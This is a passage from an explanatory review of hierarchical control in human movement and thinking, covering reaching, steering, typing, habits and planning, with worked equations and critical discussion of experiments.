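J = Σ [w_p(p − p*)² + w_v v² + w_f f² + w_r u²]

The sum runs over the time steps of the movement, where p is the hand's position, p* the target's position, v the hand's velocity, f the muscle force and u the command. Each weight w sets how much its term matters. For a quick reach, Česonis and Franklin normally set the first three weights to zero until the last step. The hand can then take any path as long as it ends close to the target and almost at rest, but effort counts throughout. If the target is a wide bar, sideways position hardly matters even at the end, so correcting a sideways push would mostly waste effort.

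For example, suppose two fingers press on a plate with forces that must add up to 10 newtons, and one presses with 6 newtons and the other with 4. A controller that held each finger to its own set point of 5 newtons would correct them by −1 and +1 newtons, even though the total is already right.

The best policy is to make neither correction, because both would take effort and could make the total worse, since larger motor commands carry more noise. Suppose the noise in each command has a standard deviation of a fifth of the command's size and the two fingers' noise is independent. The two corrections would then add 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the variance of the total, which is a typical error of about 0.28 newtons where there was none before.

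Now suppose the fingers press with 6 and 5 newtons, so the total is 1 too high. If the corrections are u₁ and u₂, the cost (ignoring noise) is

(1 + u₁ + u₂)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

where r is the price of effort. The cost is lowest when both corrections equal −1/(2 + r). With r = 0.5, each finger presses 0.4 newtons less, which gives 5.6 and 4.6. The second finger moves away from 5 even though it was already there, because sharing the correction takes less effort than leaving it all to the first. The remaining excess of 0.2 newtons would cost more effort to remove than it is worth.

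This is the *minimal intervention principle* of correcting only the deviations that harm the task. It predicts that each finger's force will vary more from trial to trial than the total force does, because differences between the fingers can build up uncorrected. Similarly, people reaching for a wide bar should end up at scattered points along it, and in the cursor experiments they did.

One objection is that a researcher who chooses the cost function after seeing the behaviour can make the theory fit almost any result. The prediction about wide targets is less open to this objection because the shape of the target determines which errors matter. The claim that people find the best possible policy is harder to test, because a policy that was only good enough could also leave harmless errors uncorrected.

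### Predicting what the senses will report

Even a good policy works with old information, because the hand keeps moving while the signals travel. Franklin and Wolpert (2011), in *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control*, list prediction as one way the brain may limit the harm from these delays. A forward model can use a copy of the command sent to the muscles, called an *efference copy*, to estimate where the arm is now. Pruszynski notes that the long-latency response already reflects predictions about the arm's future state, based on the loads a person has come to expect.

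Prediction also keeps stabilising reflexes from resisting intended movements. When a fly turns, for example, the scene sweeps across its eyes, which would normally trigger a reflex that turns it back. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* analyses a controller modelled on how insects seem to avoid this. One pathway sends the complete command for the turn. Another predicts the resulting sensory signal and subtracts it from the actual one, so the reflex receives only the difference. The paper calls the subtracted signal an "efference copy", whether or not it comes from a copy of the command. Recordings in fruit flies support the idea. Visual neurons cancel the expected motion during spontaneous turns, but not during turns that correct for an outside disturbance.

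The mathematics shows which delays this removes. In the notation engineers use here, passing a signal through two processes in a row amounts to multiplying them. Let X₀ be the desired state and X the actual one. C₂ converts the desired state into a command, P is the body's response to a command, H is the sensors with their delay, and C₁ is the stabilising feedback controller. A perfect forward model predicts a sensory report of C₂PH for each unit of desired change. This cancels the real report, so the feedback controller does nothing and

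X = C₂PX₀

H does not appear in this equation, so slow or noisy sensors don't affect the intended movement. A disturbance U, which acts on the body through P_d, comes without a prediction, and its effect is

X = P_dU/(1 + HC₁P)

H remains in this equation, so the delay still matters.

The analysis used 36 simulated systems to compare this insect-inspired controller with ordinary feedback and with a Smith predictor, which steers a simulation of the body that has no delay and uses the senses to correct the simulation. Each controller had about the same limit on how hard it could push. On average, the insect-inspired controller settled within two per cent of a new target in 0.20 seconds, and the Smith predictor in 0.84 seconds. Ordinary feedback took 0.79 seconds without a sensory delay and 1.18 seconds with a delay of 100 milliseconds. But all three designs handle disturbances about equally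 well if they use the same feedback controller.

These results depend on an accurate forward model. In one simulation, the predictive controller settled slightly off target when each command suddenly produced only 80 per cent of its usual effect and the sensors registered changes rather than absolute position. The simulated systems were also far simpler than a human arm. Direct evidence from single neurons is harder to obtain in primates than in flies.

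### A policy prepared in advance

A correction starts sooner than a new movement, as we would expect if the nervous system has already worked out a policy. Franklin gives a delay of about 150 milliseconds between a visual signal and the first muscle activity of a new movement, but only 100 milliseconds for a correction to a movement under way. He suggests that a new movement takes longer because the nervous system first has to compute the gains.

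Two other findings fit this account. People take longer to start a voluntary movement when they have more alternatives, but having more possible corrections does not slow a fast correction. And when the hand is still, the quick response to a cursor jump almost disappears, leaving mainly a response after 230 milliseconds. Smeets and colleagues instead attribute the quicker start to a correction skipping the step of detecting that something has changed. Franklin regards the two explanations as largely compatible, since gains that are already active would make that step unnecessary.

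A prepared policy can also be wrong. Franklin cites experiments in which the task changed along with the disturbance. People's first responses were still fast but not always appropriate, and in one case the right correction came only after about 160 milliseconds. The early response to a cursor jump near an obstacle follows the same pattern.

De Comite, Crevecoeur and Lefèvre, in *Online modification of goal-directed control in human reaching movements* (2021), measured how quickly people can replace a policy during a movement. Fourteen people reached for a target 25 centimetres away that was either a small square or a bar 30 centimetres wide. On some trials, the target switched from one shape to the other during the reach and a robot pushed the hand sideways with a force of 9 newtons. The muscles' response to the push matched the new shape within 150 milliseconds of the switch. De Comite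 and colleagues attribute about 100 milliseconds to visual delay, which leaves about 50 for changing the policy. In a second experiment, with seventeen people, obstacles appeared or disappeared during the reach, and changing the policy took about 30 milliseconds longer.

In the simplest hierarchy, the slow layer chooses a set point and the fast layer corrects any deviation from it. According to these findings, the slow layer in human movement also determines in advance which deviations the fast layer should correct and how strongly. A cyclist who sees a drop on the left of the trail could prepare stronger corrections to leftward errors before the wheel hits a stone. The response to the stone would then be quick and suit the goal, without a new decision after the impact.

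The model by Česonis and Franklin explicitly divides control between a planning controller, which calculates how long the reach should take, and an executing controller, which uses that duration to set the feedback gains. After a disturbance, the planner revises the duration, which changes the gains. The planner alone produces realistic durations, but unlike people's corrections, its corrections don't vary in strength with the time left to reach the target. The executing controller reproduces that variation but can't set the duration itself. Some researchers argue, however, that a single optimal controller would make separate layers unnecessary.

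Česonis and Franklin fitted the planner to the durations of people's movements, and had earlier found that another kind of planner predicted those durations equally well. The model shows that a planner and a fast controller can divide the work this way, but not whether the brain computes the duration by the same method.

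## Do skilled people plan and correct at the same time?

A reach takes about a second, which gives researchers little time to observe a planner and a corrector separately. Driving and typing last longer, and an experimenter can change the information one layer needs without changing the rest. A simulator can hide the distant road but show the near road, and a computer can show a typist a different word from the one they typed. Such experiments show that skilled people look ahead and correct errors during the same stretch of activity. The evidence that two separate loops do this is stronger for typing than for steering.

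### The far road and the near road

Edmund Donges proposed an influential model of steering in 1978. At its *guidance level*, the driver looks at the road ahead and turns the wheel to suit the coming bend, without waiting to see the result. At its *stabilisation level*, the driver corrects whatever deviation from the path remains. In simplified form, the angle of the steering wheel at time t is

δ(t) = Kκ(t + T) + h₁y(t − τ) + h₂ψ(t − τ) + h₃c(t − τ)

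The first term is feedforward. In it, K converts κ(t + T), the curvature of the road the car will reach T seconds from now, into wheel angle. The other three terms are feedback, which arrives after a delay τ. They correct the car's sideways error y, its direction error ψ, and the difference c between the curvature of its path and that of the road. The weights h₁, h₂ and h₃ set how strongly the driver responds to each.

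The first term works only if the driver knows the car. The software project Eclipse, which offers a simulated driver based on the model, attributes this term to the driver's experience of how the vehicle behaves. Someone who borrows a car with less responsive steering than their own will turn the wheel too little at the first bend. The car will run wide, and the feedback terms will have to bring it back.

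Donges estimated the model's parameters from drives in a simulator and found that the parameters of both levels depended on conditions such as speed and the sharpness of the bends. But a two-part model can also describe a driver who has only one control loop. A single controller could take in the road ahead and the car's current errors, then choose the wheel angle that would keep future errors smallest. For a car with simple dynamics, that controller's rule would also be a sum of feedforward and feedback terms.

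The guidance level is also slow only in that it looks further ahead. In the equation it updates as often as the stabilisation level, and the road supplies the path, so there is no goal to choose. In some later driver models, the anticipatory part recomputes only occasionally while the compensatory part runs all the time.

Land and Horwood (1995), in *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, had people steer along a winding road in a simple simulator that showed only one or two narrow horizontal strips of the road. With only a distant strip, drivers followed the bends smoothly but kept a poor position in the lane. With only a near strip, they held their position better, but their steering was jerky. With both strips, they drove about as well as when they could see the whole road.

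At low speed, drivers could steer by the near strip of road alone. At higher speed, the same strip gives less warning and errors build up faster, so a driver who relies on feedback makes large, late corrections and the car starts to swing from side to side.

### How one loop could do both jobs

These results fit Donges's two levels well, and Land and Horwood interpreted them that way. However, simple geometry explains much of the pattern without a second loop. Suppose a car points along the road in a bend of radius r, and is a distance y too far towards the outside. The driver looks at the middle of the lane a distance d ahead. For small angles, that point lies to the inside of the car's direction by an angle (in radians) of

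d/(2r) + y/d

The first part comes from the bend and grows with distance, while the second comes from the car's position in the lane and shrinks with distance. For a bend with a 100-metre radius and a car half a metre too far out, the angles are roughly as follows:

| Distance of the point ahead | Angle due to the bend | Angle due to the car's position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.4° | 5.7° |
| 10 m | 2.9° | 2.9° |
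| 40 m | 11.5° | 0.7° |

A distant strip of road therefore shows a lot about the bend and very little about the car's position in the lane, while a near strip does the reverse. Any driver who could not see one of the strips would make the kind of error that Land and Horwood saw, however many control loops the driver used to steer.

A driver with a single loop could also steer by one point at a middle distance. If the driver turns the wheel in proportion to the angle of a point ten metres ahead, the same movement follows the bend and corrects the car's position. Simulator measurements suggest that people do something close to this. On both straight and winding roads, drivers' steering fitted a simple compensatory rule that reduces the angle to an aim point between a quarter and three-quarters of a second ahead, which is 5 to 15 metres at 20 metres a second.

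Brain imaging gives some evidence that the brain processes the two kinds of information in different regions. Billington, Field and colleagues (2009) showed people simulated travel along a road, either forwards or backwards. Distant road edges helped people judge their heading when they travelled forwards, but not when they travelled backwards and the edges showed only where they had been. Only forward travel increased activity in parts of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. When people had only the near road to guide them, a different region that responds to visual motion was active instead. However, the participants were judging their direction rather than steering, so both regions could still send information to a single controller.

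The steering experiments are strong evidence that people use two sources of information, but weaker evidence that they use two control loops. The cycling experiments described earlier add evidence from timing, since people took much longer to respond to a change in the trail than to a bump.

### Watching the eyes

Where a person looks can indicate what information they are collecting at that moment. Heinrich recorded the gaze of students at the University of Potsdam while they steered a spaceship falling through a corridor of obstacles. The ship stays in one place on the screen and the scene scrolls up past it, so an obstacle reaches the ship roughly a second and a half after it appears. Players press one key to move left and another to move right.

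The game has two kinds of disturbance. *Input noise* makes the keys unreliable. A key normally moves the ship 6 pixels per frame, but with noise the computer draws each step at random from a normal distribution centred on 6. The ship may move too far, hardly at all or even the wrong way, and the player can't predict which. *Drift* pushes the ship sideways by 3 pixels per frame in certain sections of the corridor. A red bar beside the wall shows where the section is and which way the push will go. The ship takes about three-quarters of a second to fall through a section, and if the player did nothing, it would move 135 pixels sideways, nearly four times its width.

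The larger of the two gaze studies, which also appeared in *Cognitive Science* in 2025, had three experiments, with 27, 6 and 26 participants. An eye tracker recorded gaze position 2,000 times a second. Heinrich and his co-authors sorted the *fixations*, the moments when the gaze rests on one place, by their distance from the ship. A clustering algorithm put the boundary between near and far fixations at 5.0 to 5.7 degrees of visual angle, or seven to eight centimetres on the screen. The third experiment included hidden drift, which pushed the ship without showing a red bar, and fake drift, which showed the bar but didn't push the ship.

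| Experiment | Near fixations | Far fixations |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and visible drift | Closer to the ship with strong noise than with weak noise; no change with drift | No change with noise or drift |
| Five levels of noise | Farther, closer, farther and closer again as noise rose | Closer at the first two increases, farther at the third, no change at the fourth |
| Visible, hidden and fake drift | No change with drift of any kind | Farther when more drift sections were on the screen; no change with hidden or fake drift |

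The results only partly fit Heinrich's conclusion that unpredictable disturbances make people monitor the ship more closely, while predictable ones make them look further ahead. If that were right, each kind of disturbance would mainly affect the gaze that serves one layer, which would be good evidence for two layers. But visible drift moved the far fixations in the third experiment and not in the first, which had about as many participants. Hidden drift gives no warning, so like noise it should have drawn people's gaze towards the ship, but it did not.

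The effects of noise are also very small. In the first experiment, near fixations were 0.09 degrees closer under strong noise than under weak noise, a difference of little more than a millimetre on the screen. One extra obstacle in view moved them outwards by 0.07 degrees.

The other gaze study in the dissertation seems to offer clearer support. It sorted fixations by their distance from the ship, their duration, and their distance from the nearest obstacle. Near fixations were on average 2.5 degrees from the ship and lasted 240 milliseconds, while far fixations were 8.2 degrees away and lasted 178 milliseconds. As noise increased, near fixations became shorter and moved closer to the ship. Far fixations became longer and moved away from obstacles, towards open space where the player might have meant to steer.

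However, this study is probably not independent of the second experiment in the table. Both had six participants and 31,505 fixations, and their noise levels match if one study gives them in pixels and the other in multiples of the normal six-pixel step. Their results also agree better than their descriptions suggest. One analysis fitted a single trend across all the noise levels and found that near fixations moved inwards, while the other compared each level with the one before and found that they moved in and out. Adding up the changes between levels gives an overall inward shift of about the same size as the trend, roughly two millimetres on the screen.

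It is also uncertain whether there are two kinds of fixation. In the three experiments, the researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, so it would have found two in any data. The other study tried every number from two to ten, and two gave the best score. But that score can't be calculated for one group, because it compares how close each fixation is to its own group and to the next nearest group. Fixations could vary in distance from the ship without forming distinct types.

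A single controller could also produce both near and far looks, because a player has only one pair of eyes and needs information from more than one place. Gaze data can show that people alternate between looking near and far, but not whether they alternate between correcting and planning, because they may keep planning while they look at the ship and can still see the ship in peripheral vision while they look ahead. The share of far fixations didn't change consistently with noise or drift, so people seem to have kept looking both near and far in all conditions.

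How often players finished gives some further evidence of planning. In the block with hidden drift, where half of the drift sections had no red bar to warn players, the odds of completing a run were about 60 per cent lower than in the block with normal drift. The missing warnings may explain this, but all eight sections of each run also pushed the ship, compared with four in the normal block. In the first experiment, turning visible drift on made no detectable difference to how often players finished, which suggests that they could cope with pushes they saw coming. But that estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the one in the hidden-drift block. Even if the bars helped players prepare, a single controller that received the same warnings would have benefited in the same way.

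### Words and keystrokes

In steering, planned and corrective movements combine in one turn of the wheel or press of a key, so they are difficult to separate. Typing is closer to a hierarchy in which one layer sets another's goal. The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump describe skilled typing as two nested loops. The *outer loop* turns a text or a thought into words, one at a time, and the *inner loop* turns each word into keystrokes in the right order. The outer loop checks the screen for the intended word, while the inner loop relies on the feel of the fingers and the keys.

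A typist who produces 60 words a minute, at five keystrokes a word, presses a key every 200 milliseconds. That leaves very little time to choose each letter, remember where its key is and select a finger. If the outer loop handles only words, it has a second for each one.

Stafford (2014) points out that typing doesn't fit the usual distinction between automatic and controlled processes. It is fast and takes little effort, like a habit, but it is also flexible and serves a goal, like a deliberate action. This combination is easy to explain with two loops, because the outer loop can choose any word and the inner loop can type it quickly.

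Skilled typists type random strings of letters much more slowly than words, but this is weak evidence for two loops. It also fits the theory, since a random string gives the outer loop no word to pass down, but a typist who had only learned which keystroke tends to follow which would also slow down on unfamiliar sequences. A better test would give the two loops conflicting information.

### Changing what appears on the screen

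Logan and Crump ran such a test in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). Skilled typists copied single words while the computer showed what they typed. The computer sometimes secretly corrected a mistake before it appeared, and sometimes inserted one into a correctly typed word. The experimenters measured typing speed after each kind of event and asked typists whether they had typed the word correctly.

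| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | What typists usually reported | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | Correct | Normal |
| Error | Error | Error | Slower |
| Error | Correct word | Correct | Slower |
| Correct word | Error | Error | Normal |

Typists took credit for words that the computer had corrected and blamed themselves for errors that it had inserted. But they slowed down after their own errors, even when the computer had corrected them on the screen, and did not slow down after errors the computer had inserted. Typists still tended to take credit for the corrections when the experimenters told them that the computer might alter their words.

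Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors in two ways. The inner loop compares the keystroke with the intended one, and the outer loop compares the word on the screen with the intended word. The typing results are stronger evidence than the steering experiments because typists' slowing and their error reports showed opposite patterns. If a single process had detected errors for both, typists would have slowed down after the same events that they reported as errors.

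A defender of a single loop could reply that the two measures come from different times. A typist can feel a wrong keystroke almost at once but takes longer to see and recognise a wrong letter, and by then the next keystroke may already have begun. One controller might therefore slow the fingers in response to touch, then rely on the screen when the typist is later asked about the word. This would explain why inserted errors didn't slow the fingers. Corrected errors are harder to explain, because the controller would have detected a mistake and slowed the fingers but not used that information in the report. Perhaps it gives vision much more weight when the question is about a word on a screen. But a controller that uses separate evidence for movements and reports already has much of the division that Logan and Crump propose.

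A second objection is that a lapse of attention might both cause an error and slow the next few keystrokes, without any process that detects the error. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford examined this by having people type 100 sentences without seeing what they typed. Keystrokes just before an error were no slower than those before a correct keystroke, but their timing was more variable. The wrong keystroke and the ones after it were slower. This suggests that typing starts to break down shortly before an error, and that the slowing is a separate effect of detecting it. The experiment also confirms that the slowing doesn't depend on seeing the screen.

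The experiment provides less evidence about how the outer loop controls the inner one, because it only separates two ways of monitoring. One controller could in principle produce all the keystrokes while two processes checked the results.

### The cost of attending to the hands

Logan and Crump had tested that connection a year earlier, in *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (2009). Before each word, a cue told skilled typists to type either all of its letters or only those typed with one hand. For the word "train", a touch-typist following the left-hand cue would type T, R and A and leave out I and N. People were much slower and less accurate when they had to type only one hand's letters.

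Leaving out letters did not in itself disrupt typing. When the experimenters marked the same letters with colour, typing did not suffer in the same way. In another experiment, the cue to use one hand disrupted typing even when the words needed only that hand and typists had no letters to leave out.

In the two-loop account, the outer loop passes words to the inner loop and has no information about which hand types which letter. To follow the instruction, the outer loop has to monitor the hands and slow the inner loop enough to stop a wrong keystroke in time. The disruption therefore comes from making the slow layer supervise details it normally leaves to the fast one.

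A simpler explanation is that the hand cue is harder to follow. Colours show directly which letters to type, whereas the typist has to work out which ones belong to the left hand, and that would take time even with a single controller. But it would be odd for this step to be hard, since the same people send each letter to the correct hand several times a second. They seem able to use this knowledge when typing but not when following an instruction about typing. Snyder, Logan and colleagues found a similar gap in 2014, when they asked skilled typists to fill in a blank keyboard from memory. On average, the typists placed only about fifteen of the 26 letters correctly.

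Attending to the details of a movement can harm other skills too, but apparently only once the movement has become automatic. Beilock and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, had footballers dribble a ball around cones while either keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball or listening for a particular word in a stream of words. Experienced players using their right foot, their better one, were slower when they attended to the foot than when they listened for the word. Novices showed the opposite pattern, and so did the experienced players when they used their left foot. A general shortage of attention can't explain this, because the same two tasks had opposite effects on the same players depending on which foot they used.

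## Do deliberation and habit divide thinking in the same way?

An experienced footballer dribbles automatically, but this is not a habit in the strict sense, because each touch depends on where the ball has rolled. A habit repeats a response whatever its result, while compensation varies the response to keep the result the same. A heating timer set for six every morning works like a habit and heats the house even on an unusually warm morning, when a thermostat, which works like a compensating layer, would leave the boiler off.

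Habit and compensation also differ when the goal changes. Compensation adjusts to the new goal at once, as heating does when you turn down a thermostat, while a habit continues unchanged, like a heating timer that nobody has reset. Evidence that people have both habits and deliberate plans therefore supports a split between slow and fast control, but it doesn't by itself support the claim that one layer chooses goals and another corrects deviations from them, because habits don't correct deviations.

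### Slips and the supervisory system

The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed an influential account of routine and deliberate control in the 1980s. Each familiar action has a *schema*, a learned routine such as filling a kettle or driving home. A person's surroundings and the routines already under way raise the activation of related schemas. Conflicting schemas suppress one another, and one takes control when its activation passes a threshold. This competition, which Norman and Shallice called *contention scheduling*, needs no deliberate attention.

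The slow part is the *supervisory attentional system*. It intervenes when a task is new, dangerous or difficult, when something has gone wrong, or when a person has to resist a strong habit. It influences the choice of action indirectly, by raising the activation of some schemas and lowering that of others. Suppose a driver wants to buy milk on the way home. At the junction, the schema for turning left towards home has an activation of 5, and the one for turning right towards the shop has 3. If the supervisory system adds 3 to the schema for turning right, that schema wins by 6 to 5. If the driver's attention lapses, the schema for turning left wins and the driver goes home without the milk.

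Psychologists call it a *capture error* when a stronger routine takes over behaviour that began with another aim. Volunteers who kept diaries of such slips for James Reason mostly reported making them while preoccupied, during well-practised tasks in familiar places. Some patients with frontal lobe damage show a more extreme version, which is what contention scheduling would produce without supervision. In the 1980s, François Lhermitte described patients who picked up and used whatever objects he put in front of them, without being asked.

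Diaries record only the slips that people notice, and a single system that sometimes lost track of its goal could make the same mistakes. Slips also don't separate planning from compensation. The driver who turns left by mistake still steers around parked cars and brakes for the lights, so the fast corrections work normally even though the car is heading to the wrong destination.

### Preparing early or reacting late

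Todd Braver's theory of *dual mechanisms of control* is closer to the division between planning and compensation, because both of its modes serve the current goal. In *proactive control*, a person keeps the goal in mind before it is needed. In *reactive control*, the person recalls it only when something shows that it matters. The driver could think about milk all the way to the junction, or rely on the shop's sign as a reminder.

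Researchers often compare the two modes with a task in which people see one letter and then another. They press a target key for A then X, and a different key for any other pair. Typically, 70 per cent of pairs are A then X. The other 30 per cent are split equally between A then another letter, another letter then X, and pairs with neither letter.

After an A, the next letter is X seven times out of eight. A person who prepares the target key in advance is usually quick but tends to make mistakes when a different letter follows the A. A person who waits for the second letter and then recalls the first avoids this problem, but has trouble when an X follows some other letter, because X usually calls for the target key. Young adults tend to show the pattern expected from early preparation, and older adults the one expected from late recall. A general difference in ability would not explain this,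 because each approach does better on one kind of pair and worse on another.

The theory of proactive and reactive control describes two times at which a slow process can act. The two modes resemble feedforward and feedback, but reactive control isn't a fast layer, because recalling a goal takes time. In Braver's account, both modes use the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is active continuously in proactive control and briefly in reactive control.

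### Changing what an action is worth

Experimenters can distinguish a habit from a goal-directed action by making the result of the action less desirable. In the usual *devaluation test*, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets the rat eat its fill of that food, or makes it ill after it eats some, and returns it to the lever. Pressing no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn during the test that the result is now unpleasant. A goal-directed rat presses less because it remembers what the lever used to deliver, while a rat acting from habit presses about as much as before. In an experiment Christopher Adams published in 1982, devaluation reduced pressing in rats trained with 100 rewarded presses but not in rats trained with 500.

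A rat that keeps pressing may also be confused, or may have forgotten which food the lever delivers. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, therefore object to treating every failure of the test as a sign of habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, looked for more direct evidence. They trained rats to make one response to one signal and a different response to another, with the same reward for both. After devaluation, the rats kept responding and still matched each response to its signal, which a confused rat would be less likely to do.

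The test has been much less successful with people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had already eaten their fill of, while people who had trained for one day pressed less. Three later studies, by de Wit, Pool, Gera and their colleagues, did not find this effect of training. In two of them, most participants kept pressing after either amount of training. Pool and Gera suggested that the task produced habits so readily that one day was enough.

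Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money in place of food. After one or three days of training, one of the two rewards became a loss. Both groups then pressed much less for it, and the extra training did not significantly change the size of the drop. A clustering algorithm put 36 students in the group that adjusted less. This group included 24 of the 55 students with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three, the opposite of what we would expect if extra training had formed habits.

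Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued reward more highly, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relation when they reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so poor devaluation may explain only some of the persistent pressing. But poor devaluation is still a serious problem for the claim that most people in those studies had formed a habit in a day.

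Stress has not reliably produced habits either. Schwabe and Wolf reported that stressed people kept responding for food after eating their fill of it. But a 2025 experiment, *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, found no shift toward habit after acute stress.

Habits may be easier to find outside the laboratory. A week-long study, reported in 2025 by the research news service AlphaGalileo, prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day to say what they were doing. About 65 per cent of the behaviour they described had begun out of habit. But their answers do not show whether they would have continued an action after they stopped wanting its result. Someone who makes coffee every morning without deciding to, for example, might still stop on the day it tastes bad.

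### Habits that appear when time is short

People may form habits in the laboratory but have enough time to override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* by controlling how long people could prepare each response. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old one, so by that measure they had formed no habit.

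Next, people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people could only guess. With about 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key for the swapped symbols. With more time, they mostly pressed the new key. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, pressing the old key was 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

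Hardwick and colleagues explain this with two processes that prepare responses in parallel. The habitual response is ready at time T_A and the goal-directed one at a later time T_B, and both times vary from trial to trial. Whichever response is in place when the person has to move is the one they make. Leaving aside guesses and lapses, the chance of a habitual error at time t is

P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

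Suppose that by 450 milliseconds the old response is ready on 80 per cent of trials and the new one on 30 per cent. The person will make a habitual error on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of trials. By 900 milliseconds, when the new response might be ready on 98 per cent of trials, the rate is at most 2 per cent. If practice speeds up the old response so that it is ready on 95 per cent of trials by 450 milliseconds, the error rate at that time rises to about 67 per cent, even though the habit is no harder to override.

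Speed also seems to explain why habitual errors increased with longer practice. Fourteen other people trained for 20 days and made more of these errors than the four-day group when they had to respond quickly. Hardwick and colleagues predicted the increase closely by taking the model they had fitted to the four-day group and changing only how soon the old response was ready. But people with four days of practice still sometimes pressed the old key even when they had 900 to 1,200 milliseconds to prepare.

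Time pressure reveals habits better in some tests than in others. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training. One group, of 28 people, then had to switch responses for some pictures. With 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare, they were correct on 64 per cent of the switched pictures and 89 per cent of the others. Errors on the switched pictures fell by 19 percentage points when people had another 300 milliseconds, and by 28 points when they had more than 1.1 seconds.

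The other group, of 29 people, had to stop responding for a reward that had lost its value. Their unwanted responses rose slightly with more time, although much of the rise came from two people who seem to have ignored the instructions. Under time pressure, people also withheld more responses they should have made. After correcting for this, Rafei and colleagues found that habit-like behaviour declined slightly with more time, but much less than in the switching group. Holding back a response may be easier than replacing it with another. The study had no group with minimal training, so some of the early errors may have had nothing to do with habit.

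The slips themselves could also be goal-directed. Buabang and colleagues argued in 2023 that people may act on an out-of-date belief about which response leads to which result. Someone who briefly forgets that the keys have changed would press the old key on purpose. For this to explain Hardwick's experiment, the old belief would have to come to mind sooner than the new one, which is possible after 4,000 trials of practice. The timing is good evidence that an old response becomes available before a new one, but weaker evidence that people make the old response regardless of its result.

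### Planning across two steps

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a popular task designed to detect habit and planning in the same series of choices. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a space-travel version. A player picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets and picks one of two aliens there, who may give treasure. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so players have to keep learning.

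The task compares two kinds of learning from reward. A *model-based* learner, or planner, uses where the ships tend to go to work out which is more likely to reach the better planet. A *model-free* learner keeps a running score for each ship and raises it after a reward, whichever planet the ship reached. Researchers commonly treat this learner as a model of habit.

Suppose ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the purple one. For simplicity, each planet has one alien, every option starts with an estimated value of 0.5, and each result moves an estimate a fifth of the way towards 1 (treasure) or 0 (nothing). The player takes ship A, which makes a rare trip to the purple planet.

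| Result on the purple planet | Planner's values for A and B | Planner's next choice | Habit learner's values for A and B | Habit learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 0.53 and 0.57 | Switch to B | 0.6 and 0.5 | Repeat A |
| Nothing | 0.47 and 0.43 | Repeat A | 0.4 and 0.5 | Switch to B |

After treasure, for example, the planner values the purple planet at 0.6. Ship A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and ship B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The two learners would make the same choice after a common trip, so only their choices after rare trips distinguish them.

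People's choices usually look like a mixture of deliberation and habit. Kool and colleagues cite an experiment in which the signs of planning almost vanished on trials where players also had to remember numbers. In another, magnetic stimulation that disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex made choices look more habitual. Both results suggest that planning uses limited mental resources, but people who lacked those resources could have switched to a simpler strategy without having a separate habit system.

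The habit learner in the table also isn't habitual in the strict sense. It switches ships after a single failure, whereas a person with a firm habit would take ship A in both rows. Like the planner, it responds to results, but it uses them differently.

Other critics question whether the task can identify either kind of learning. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) gave players more detailed instructions, and the players' choices then showed little or no sign of model-free learning. The pair's 2018 poster on the work describes groups of 21 and 24 people who heard a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare trips. In simulations, planners with a mistaken idea of the task produced the same mixed pattern that researchers had attributed to two systems.

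The opposite error is also possible. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning in some versions of the task. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments* (2025), a study of people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, used a version of the task and found no evidence of planning even in healthy participants. The patients did plan less well in a board game that required looking several moves ahead.

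People may also have little reason to plan in the original task, since planners earned no more than model-free learners in simulations by Kool and colleagues. The task can still show that choices change with instructions or mental load, but a mixture of choices is not enough to show that two systems produced it.

### Rivals or a hierarchy

In most accounts, habit and planning each propose an action, and an arbitration process chooses between them, for example by favouring the more certain one or by weighing the benefit of planning against its effort. The experiment with tones fits this description, since two responses compete for one opportunity to move.

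Mice seem to switch abruptly from deliberation to habit. *Habits form far faster than science previously thought*, from Johns Hopkins University, describes mice that always had sour water in their cages and could earn plain water by responding to a sound. At first they responded only when they wanted plain water. Then, from one trial to the next, they began to respond every time, though some later went back to responding selectively. The researchers suspect that a brain region controls the change, but a sudden change in behaviour doesn't establish that a separate controller caused it.

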